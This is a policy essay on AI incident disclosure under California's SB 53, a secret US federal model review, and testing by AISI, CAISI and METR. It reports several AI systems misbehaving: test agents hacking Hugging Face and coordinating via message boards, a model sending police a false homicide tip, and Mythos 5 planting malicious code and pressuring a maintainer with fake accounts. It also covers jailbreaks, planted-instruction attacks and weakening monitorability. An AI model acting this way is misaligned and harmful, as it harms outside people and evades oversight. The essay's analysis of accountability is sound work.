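None of these rules requires developers to report directly to the people who would suffer the harm. Those people hear what the general public hears, or they depend on officials. The question of whether officials can receive a warning on citizens' behalf is more pressing when a national government reviews a model in secret.

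### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the EU's authorities but had no duty to report to California, because the state judged the break-in to be below its act's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar but less serious escapes a few days later, which didn't trigger the act either.

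Most categories of critical safety incident, including loss of control, require actual harm. The break-in killed nobody and evidently did far less than $1 billion of damage, which leaves the category for deception. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the models worked together through message boards without human involvement. That at least resembles an attempt to avoid oversight, but it would not by itself show that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

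The committee's list of changes suggests that the gap was avoidable. Legislators narrowed some categories to incidents causing harm, and if loss of control was one of them, the original wording would have covered the break-in.

Even a wider definition would have done little for Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had 15 days to send a confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services, which may forward such reports only to other parts of government. Hugging Face had a better claim to be told than any official, because it had been attacked and needed OpenAI's records to learn how the agents had got in and what they had done. Its users had a claim too, and from 16 to 21 July they had public notice of a breach but not of who had caused it.

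On 21 August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The act already covers incidents with unreleased models, since the report form has to state whether internal use was involved. The important change is that incidents would count even if they injured nobody. The proposal's weakness is that it would not cover a model that escaped its test environment but attacked nobody.

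One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI might also gain from the change, because smaller rivals would find the new safeguards harder to afford. That is a reason to look closely at the details, but the gap in the act exists whatever OpenAI's motives are.

The state has since tried to compel OpenAI to provide information. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company after a series of incidents. Bonta sued on 16 November. California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, the suit also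 accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. No court has yet ruled on these claims. An investigation is a poor substitute for a prompt report because it begins after the harm, and the company under investigation has good reason to say as little as possible.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In the other event of July 2026, a Claude model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. About two months later, soon after detecting it, Anthropic told the police and then the public.

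No rule in the table required Anthropic to tell the police. In all three states, a false tip that injures nobody is not a critical safety incident. Giving false information to the police isn't among the crimes that can make up a catastrophic risk. The act might also not have applied to the model, which press reports identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If its training took less than 10²⁶ operations, California only encourages companies to report incidents involving it.

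Even if California required companies to report false tips, Anthropic could still have complied, because the 15 days run from the company's discovery of the incident and Anthropic told the police within about that time. The act sets no limit on how long a company may take to notice what its model has done. OpenAI's proposal would add a duty to monitor models, but it would not cover this case either, because the model got past no security controls and exposed no confidential information. A false tip might waste days of a detective's time or bring an innocent person under suspicion. Both have a reason to hear quickly, but a threshold of 50 deaths does not cover these harms.

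### The first year

The duties took effect in January 2026, and the first official report on incidents isn't due until 2027. Until then, outsiders can judge the act only by what companies have published and by known incidents that it missed. In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, an assessment by Marta Ziosi and twelve colleagues (Ziosi 2026). Ziosi and her colleagues see the act mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies are supposed to check the companies' claims.

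So far California has trusted developers more than it has verified their claims. Ziosi and colleagues write that the state still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Basic questions also remain open, such as how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Risks that were hypothetical when the act passed have since been documented, including models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. The paper's view that the government may not be hearing enough carries some weight because its authors are not hostile to the state's approach. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the state working group that first proposed it and has since joined Anthropic, and another now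 works for the Office of Emergency Services.

The state's politicians have reached a similar conclusion. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law after Newsom vetoed his stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September the governor revived parts of the vetoed bill by executive order. On 18 November the state published recommendations for new legislation, summarised in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, expand incident reporting, and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom had already signed two laws that prepare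 for outside checks, one on organisations that verify the safety of AI systems and one that creates a register of AI auditors.

The state would also gain authority to order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. SB 53 currently gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to make a company stop using a model, even if the company's confidential summary describes the model repeatedly evading its monitors. The new authority would let the state act on such a summary, but the public would still not learn its contents unless the Legislature also lifted the exemption from public records law.

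## The secret US review of new AI models

Since June 2026 the US government has been reviewing the most capable new models before their general release, under rules it refuses to publish. California also lets developers report some dangers in confidence, but the act that sets the terms is public. A developer that takes part in the federal review can tell citizens that their own government has already seen the model, and a national government has a far better claim to act for them than a state emergency office does. Whether that is enough depends on how the review works, which outsiders know mainly from an executive order, leaks to journalists and a lawsuit.

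### The order and its 30 days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was far better at hacking than earlier models. The order told officials to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

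The 30 days run before the model goes to those partners, so the government sees it first, the partners second, and everyone else some time later. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. According to The Next Web, the White House had dropped a plan for a mandatory 90-day review.

The government can have access to a model without learning what its developer knows about it. In the water case, the developer could give the NSA the model for the full 30 days without mentioning the test on the replica plant, and the agency's testers might not think to try chlorine controls themselves. The unpublished framework may require developers to share their own results, but the order does not. The order's test for review also covers only hacking, so as worded it would exclude a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

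### Two models held back in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so under export controls, which the order does not mention. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

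According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could do the same, and that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

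According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model, and Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. The department then let a small group of trusted partners, whom it did not name, use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls.

Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the aim was to let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model. OpenAI complied. It told customers about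 the request in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public on 9 July, after CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had tested it. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

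Critics don't believe the programme is voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a programme is voluntary in name only if companies have just watched the government force a rival's models off the market. The think tank has long opposed the president, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also spoke to Semafor of a "de facto licensing regime". OpenAI gave the critics some support when it said it had accepted the limits as the strongest path to broad availability, which suggests that it expected trouble if it refused.

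### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final version with a group of companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody else would get the details. According to Fortune, the companies at the meeting agreed to this. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models, whose makers do not release the underlying files, if the models have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It apparently does not define "state-of-the-art" clearly.

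On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework, the list of participants, the terms of participation and the legal basis. It made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House cybersecurity office, replied that limited resources would delay its answer, according to a court declaration that Protect Democracy filed. The group sued on 1 September.

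The first release, in mid-September, came from the White House science office and ran to 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of it redacted and learned little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. But on 30 October the cyber office, answering for all four agencies, withheld every record it had found. Protect Democracy has posted the office's letter and index on its website, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes their contents:

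| Records | Length | Grounds for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | The same privileges |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

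The office offered the draft order as its only record of the legal authority for the review. Although the draft apparently includes legal discussion, this is odd, because an order cannot show where the president got the power to issue it.

The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with what an unnamed White House official said in August. The official conceded that the framework was unclassified, adding that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By October the government was arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", under an exemption that applies only to classified information. Officials may have classified the document in between, or the August official may have been wrong. It is also doubtful that the privilege for internal deliberation applies, because courts generally apply it to the drafts and advice that precede a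 decision, and the companies were already working under this framework. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these grounds.

### Notice to an agent

A developer that had briefed the government could defend its silence towards everyone else by appealing to the law of agency. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarises American law, says in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) that notice to an agent with authority to receive it counts as notice to the principal, the person the agent acts for. A landlord can therefore notify a tenant through the tenant's lawyer. Citizens have a government partly to deal with threats they can't deal with themselves, so on this view it acts as their agent, and a developer that tells the government has told them.

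The government can also do more with a warning than residents can. It shut off Fable 5 in an afternoon. It may know things the developer doesn't, such as that a foreign intelligence service has been probing the same chlorine software, and it can receive the exact steps of an attack without revealing them to would-be poisoners. Most residents would probably rather have a competent official read the test results than read them themselves.

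Under the Restatement, though, notice to an agent doesn't count if the person who gives it knows, or has reason to know, that the agent is acting against the principal's interests. A supplier who bribes a firm's purchasing manager can't later claim that the firm knew about the faulty goods because the manager did.

The US government has interests in AI models besides its citizens' safety. It buys the models, it wants American companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, and its officials may have friends and enemies in the industry. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to the Republican Party but not the Democrats, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has shown that either abuse has happened.

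Mixed motives would not usually trigger the exception. The law allows for agents who have some interests of their own, and a government that wants both safe water and a strong AI industry is still acting for its citizens. The exception would apply if the developer had reason to think that officials would suppress the warning, for example to protect a favoured company's stock market listing. Whether it applies depends on what the developer knew at the time.

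A lesser-known exception is more troublesome: an agent's knowledge doesn't count as the principal's if the agent owes someone else a duty to keep it secret. For example, a client isn't treated as knowing a secret that their lawyer learned from another client. Under Executive Order 14409, the government receives models subject to "nondisclosure requirements". If those requirements cover what a model can do, as well as how the developer built it, then the developer has told the government, as the citizens' agent, on condition that it doesn't tell the citizens. It would be strange for the developer to then claim that the citizens had notice. Because the framework is secret, nobody outside can check what the requirements cover.

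Agents also have to keep their principals informed of facts that matter to them. So even if a briefing settles citizens' complaint against the developer, it may give them one against the government. Protect Democracy's lawsuit is such a complaint, although it concerns the review's rules, not what any company reported.

### What citizens lose

Citizens need the facts to judge whether their government acted well. If the Commerce Department withdrew Fable 5 over a trivial jailbreak, it cut off hundreds of millions of people for about two and a half weeks with little reason. If the jailbreak was serious, Anthropic had released a model it should have held back. Voters would want to restrain the department in the first case and give it more power in the second. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the danger down.

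They can't vote on it properly either. The cyber office sent its letter four days before the midterm elections of 3 November, in which Americans chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Voters knew the review existed, so they could punish the administration for its secrecy, but they couldn't tell whether the review was careful. Protect Democracy alleges that Congress has not seen the rules either, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, complained that the White House had blocked their release.

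Some people also lose the chance to prepare. A resident can do little about a vague threat to the water, but the manager of her water plant could disconnect the dosing controls from the internet for a month. The manager will hear in time if the plant, or a company that maintains its software, is a trusted partner. The order allows for this, because its partners are meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. But the list of partners is secret, so a resident can't find out whether anyone responsible for her water is on it, and a manager whose plant is left off has no published criteria to appeal to.

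### Three tests of secrecy

Philosophers have long accepted that governments need some secrets and have tried to work out which ones a free people could tolerate. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose or turn everyone against the person taking it.

Kant's test applies to principles, so it permits secrecy about particular facts. A policy of keeping attack methods secret until software makers have fixed the flaw passes, because announcing the policy doesn't help attackers. A policy of giving the president's supporters new models first fails, because announcing it would cause an outcry. The administration may well be choosing its partners on a principle that would pass, but nobody can apply the test because it won't state one. Kant also warned that a principle can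 pass and still be unjust, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his principles.

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) holds that the rule of law requires laws to be known to the people who have to follow them. The administration can answer that a voluntary framework isn't law, but that answer holds only to the extent that the framework is voluntary. The book also has people choose the principles of a just society on the understanding that everyone will know them, but this condition concerns a society's most basic rules, and it would be a stretch to derive from it a duty to publish a seven-page document about testing software. Semafor reports a practical version of the problem: people in the industry worry that companies that weren't briefed may not opt in, because they don't know enough about what they would be joining.

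Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, the political theorists who wrote *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), offer the test that fits best. They accept that some policies work only in secret, but want citizens, or representatives who answer to them, to be able to debate openly whether the secrecy is justified. Police forces can announce that they use unmarked cars, and defend the practice, without identifying the cars.

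The public can object to the secrecy of the NSA's test of hacking ability because the published order announces that the test will be classified. The framework's secrecy was less open, because the same order doesn't mention it. Officials decided on it later and disclosed it through private meetings and unnamed sources, and the detailed grounds appeared only after Protect Democracy had sued. Those grounds have some value, but they amount to a list of exemptions, and citizens can do little with the claim that publication would gravely damage national security except believe it or not. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the June events as quietly removing decisions about access to AI from open politics.

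Congress could supply part of what is missing. American law requires the president to report covert operations abroad to the intelligence committees, or in extraordinary cases to eight congressional leaders, none of whom work for the president. A seven-page framework for testing AI models is surely no more sensitive, so it could be reported to them too.

### How good the reasons for secrecy are

Secrecy about the test itself is easy to defend, because a company that knew exactly which hacking tasks the NSA sets could train a model to fall just short of the threshold, and a hostile state could concentrate on attacks that the test misses. The Next Web makes a similar point and notes that the framework's critics have not answered it. Those critics are a coalition of more than two dozen groups from left and right, led in part by Americans for Responsible Innovation, that wrote to the president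 on 9 September asking for publication.

Protect Democracy has in effect conceded the point, since it is not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, similarly told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the test, but there is "no good reason to hide how the program works".

The office says it withholds the partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists. That protects the companies' business more than it protects the public. A better argument is that an unreleased model that is very good at hacking is worth stealing, and the names would help a thief find out which organisations have a copy or an account. This argument no longer applies once the model goes on general sale, and it never applied to the criteria for choosing partners.

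The Daily Signal also reports the defence that the document is still evolving. This was evidently true, since the same article describes officials considering whether to extend it to open models, which anyone can download. Publishing rules that keep changing is a nuisance, but California expects companies to publish each material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, and the federal government could do the same with its document.

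The need for speed may be the most sympathetic reason for the secrecy, though the administration does not seem to have relied on it. Officials had 60 days, and a formal rule with public comment usually takes a year or more. But they could still have published the finished seven-page document with any dangerous sentences blacked out. The office says no part of the records can be separated and released. That is hard to believe, because several companies have read the document and at least one White House official thought it was unclassified.

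### When a briefing would be enough

These arguments yield five conditions under which a confidential briefing to a government would settle what a developer owes its citizens.

| Condition | How the review does |
|---|---|
| Authority: the government may receive the warning, and accept the risk, on citizens' behalf | Partly met. Protecting citizens is its job, but it has not published the legal basis for the review |
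| Competence: it can understand the danger | Largely met for hacking. The order does not provide for tests of other dangers |
| Power to act: it can reduce the danger in time | Unclear, because the White House denies using the power it showed in June |
| Public rules: citizens know how it handles warnings | Not met |
| Later release: citizens eventually learn what it knew and did | Not met. The administration has promised no date |

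Few organisations know more about hacking than the NSA. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the order leaves the government's established evaluators of AI models in a supporting role. Limiting them to that role matters less for the water finding, which is mainly about hacking, than it would for a model that deceived its makers. CAISI did test GPT-5.6, so the evaluators are still involved in practice.

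Power is the hardest condition to score. If decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", a briefing goes to an agent that has given up its main way of protecting people. The government could still pass the flaw to the order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which would help the water plants but would do nothing about a danger that no patch can fix. If the critics are right that the government does decide, it has the power but uses it under rules that nobody can check. A developer that wants to say "the government cleared this" has to accept the critics' account, because the White House says the government doesn't clear models.

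If the government is competent and acts, the two failed conditions matter little to a resident who only wants protection, much as a patient doesn't need the hospital's procedures manual. A confidential briefing might well be enough for her, provided it included the water finding as well as access to the model. But her claim as a citizen depends on both conditions, so a briefing to this review does nothing to satisfy it.

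Two changes would help a lot. The government could publish the procedure without the test and the thresholds. It could also commit to publishing, say six months after each release, whether it reviewed the model, what it asked for and whether the company agreed.

### What the developer must publish anyway

A developer can't make the government publish anything, but it can still speak for itself. In the water case it could give the public, before the release, the same brief notice of the finding that it could give its staff, and add three things:

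- the company told the government, with the date and the agency, and the model did or did not go through the federal review;
- the government did or did not ask for changes, a delay or a limited release;
- the company is holding back the method and the name of the software until the maker has repaired it, or until a stated date.

Disclosing the first two points would put almost no burden on the developer, and citizens need them more than any others to judge a government that won't describe its own role.

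Companies have published most of these things before. On 12 June Anthropic told customers the hour the directive arrived and its best guess at the reason. Two weeks later OpenAI disclosed the government's request and said it disagreed. On 26 August, about six weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident, on the same day as an independent analysis by METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research. Protect Democracy cites this as proof that prompt disclosure is possible. However, Anthropic and OpenAI spoke up in June about restrictions that were costing them money. A company has less reason to describe the review if it passed easily or if its rival did not.

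The framework may contain confidentiality terms that bind developers as well as officials. Those terms could properly cover the results of the NSA's classified test, but they should not cover tests the developer ran itself before the government saw the model. A developer that agrees to keep its own results secret can hardly use the agreement as an excuse, because it was free to refuse. If the threat of export controls left it no real choice, most of the blame falls on the government, and the developer can at least tell the public that it is not allowed to say more.

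The government might also ask for silence about one particular danger. If the maker of the chlorine software needs three weeks, the developer should agree to wait and set a date for disclosure. Under an open-ended request for silence, however, people would run a risk that they could neither object to nor learn about later. The developer could not easily defy such a request from an agency that can close its market in ninety minutes. But no law obliges the developer to sell the model, so it can stay silent and withhold the model until it is free to publish the notice.

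## Testing agreements with safety institutes

Governments also see new models outside the secret federal review. CAISI has tested them since 2024 under agreements with the companies, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done so for slightly longer. Both institutes publish some of their results. A developer that has let them test its models therefore has a better excuse for saying little in public than one that has only briefed the White House, because independent experts have examined the models and reported what they found.

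### What the companies agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. Under the terms outlined in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would get access to major new models before and after their public release, research the risks with the companies, and suggest safety improvements. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

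Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and the government renegotiated the older ones. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, like the version that attacked the replica plant in the water case. Experts from other parts of government may join the tests, which can take place in classified settings. NIST lists the purposes as sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements, and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition, but does not include informing the public.

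Britain's arrangements are voluntary too. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that several developers promised the British government "early or priority access" to their models, but access has not always come early. AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after Google had released it, and in September 2026 British testers had to wait for new models.

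NIST did not explain in either announcement who may publish the results, whether a company can object, or what the institute must keep secret. It also did not mention any power to stop a release, and non-binding agreements could hardly create one. The Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, did force Fable 5 off the market in June, but it used export controls. AISI has no such power either, and it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". If either institute repeated the attack in the water case, it could tell the company, its own government and perhaps the public, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

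Access is also of little use to testers without enough time. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). An institute given a week might truthfully report that it found no way to use the model to attack a water plant, but only because it ran out of time.

### What the institutes have published

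AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is a good example of what a tester can tell the public. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In one of the report's two kinds of test, called capture the flag, the model had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

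The second kind was a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI calls The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

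AISI also said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed a simulation called Cooling Tower, which involves the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial controls. In the water case, a careless summary of this result would have reassured people who run water plants. In May, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version had beaten all of AISI's attack simulations, presumably including Cooling Tower, which would justify the warning.

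AISI's report on Mythos Preview provided an independent measurement of a leap in hacking ability that Anthropic had already announced. AISI's estimate of the trend was new information, because it depended on comparing models from rival companies. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster rate, though The Decoder notes that this may have been a one-time jump. Any single company could have published its own scores but would have had trouble testing its rivals' unreleased models.

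CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it has published reports on far fewer models. In November 2024, CAISI and AISI published a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after Anthropic released it. The American testers found that publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. A similar report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

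In September 2025 CAISI published one of its most critical reports, an evaluation of downloadable models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had no agreement with it. The evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to encounter. DeepSeek had published little about these risks, so the finding was probably new to most of its users. CAISI may be freer to criticise companies that don't give it access, but it also works for a government that wants American models to win. Either would explain why it chose to criticise DeepSeek.

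AISI has tested more than 30 systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines the results into trends because, AISI says, policymakers, industry leaders and the public need to understand how fast AI is developing. Such trends can inform voters about the industry without identifying which company to worry about. AISI made a similar choice in December 2026, when it reported on monitoring. Companies commonly have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning so that they can stop the monitored agent before it does harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the accompanying paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), reported that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

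The evidence came from testing models before release, so the public could not have collected it. But the newest model in the tests appears only under the code name DERWENT, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that AISI did not disclose who made it. Anonymity may well have been a condition of access. As a result, outsiders can't ask the developer what it plans to do about the result, and customers can't take it into account when choosing a model.

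AISI was more forthcoming about a failure in its own tests. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately left on, as a real attacker would have. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) says that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It says the attempt did no real-world harm.

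AISI published an incident report on 4 August, and AISI and Anthropic both published their investigations on 23 October. Otherwise, the maintainer might have noticed something odd, but hardly anyone else could have found out that the agent belonged to a government testing body. The report embarrassed AISI as well as Anthropic, so it is decent evidence that the institute will publish unwelcome findings, at least about a model that is already public.

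### METR's review of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR does similar work without government authority. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a report, among other things, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It kept a full version and published a redacted one, *Risk Report* (2026). The redacted version has a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of models, covering automated checks after the fact, measures that block dangerous actions, and the limitations of both.

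METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers relied solely on the full version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability is also the reason for reassurance most likely to stop applying, because the models keep getting more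 capable.

The full version contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This directly affects the company's argument, because monitoring is meant to help catch a misaligned model before it does serious damage.

A careful reader of the public version could not have made that correction. That version includes a long appendix and some unflattering admissions, such as an episode in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz viewed the document favourably because he presumed that Anthropic had not left out the worst. That was reasonable given how much the company admitted, but METR's review gives grounds to doubt it, at least about monitoring. Even after reading the review,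 nobody outside knows whether the missing examples describe one gap that Anthropic has since closed or a pattern that continues.

A second review, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, allows a closer comparison of the company's public and private statements. Anthropic told the public that its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

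In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was true of its central estimate but gave readers a misleading idea of how close the company was to that threshold. Only someone who had seen the private figures could have pointed that out.

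Outside reviewers can also get a company to publish more. METR (2026) released two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report. The second took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text, and an appendix described how the two versions differed.

### The case for leaving it to testers

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

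Expert testers are better able than the public to understand the evidence and check it. A resident who reads in a system card that a model can't poison her water has only the company's word for it, and would have better reason to believe an institute that had tried the attack itself. Testers can also review details that nobody should publish, such as the exact steps of the attack.

Kolt and colleagues propose a full reporting system along these lines. Developers would give their safety test results, incident records and evidence of dangerous abilities to governments, independent experts, and other developers that contribute reports. Only governments would also receive details of how companies train their models. The public would not receive the reports, but would presumably benefit from better decisions. The government bodies that receive the reports would need good security, technical competence,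 legal authority to act, and independence.

Security is difficult for testers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that it had exposed by mistake. It believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. After the July incident, AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests, and it resumed most of its work only around the end of September. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute now controls internet access more tightly and monitors tests while they run. Each additional tester is another place from which a dangerous method could leak or a model could escape, which is an argument for having a few careful testers.

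### Whose goodwill the testers need

Companies can stop cooperating with testers whenever they like, and critics doubt that testers can be a real check under those conditions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not one because it has too few staff, is too close to the companies, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with ties like these would often have to step aside from an audit.

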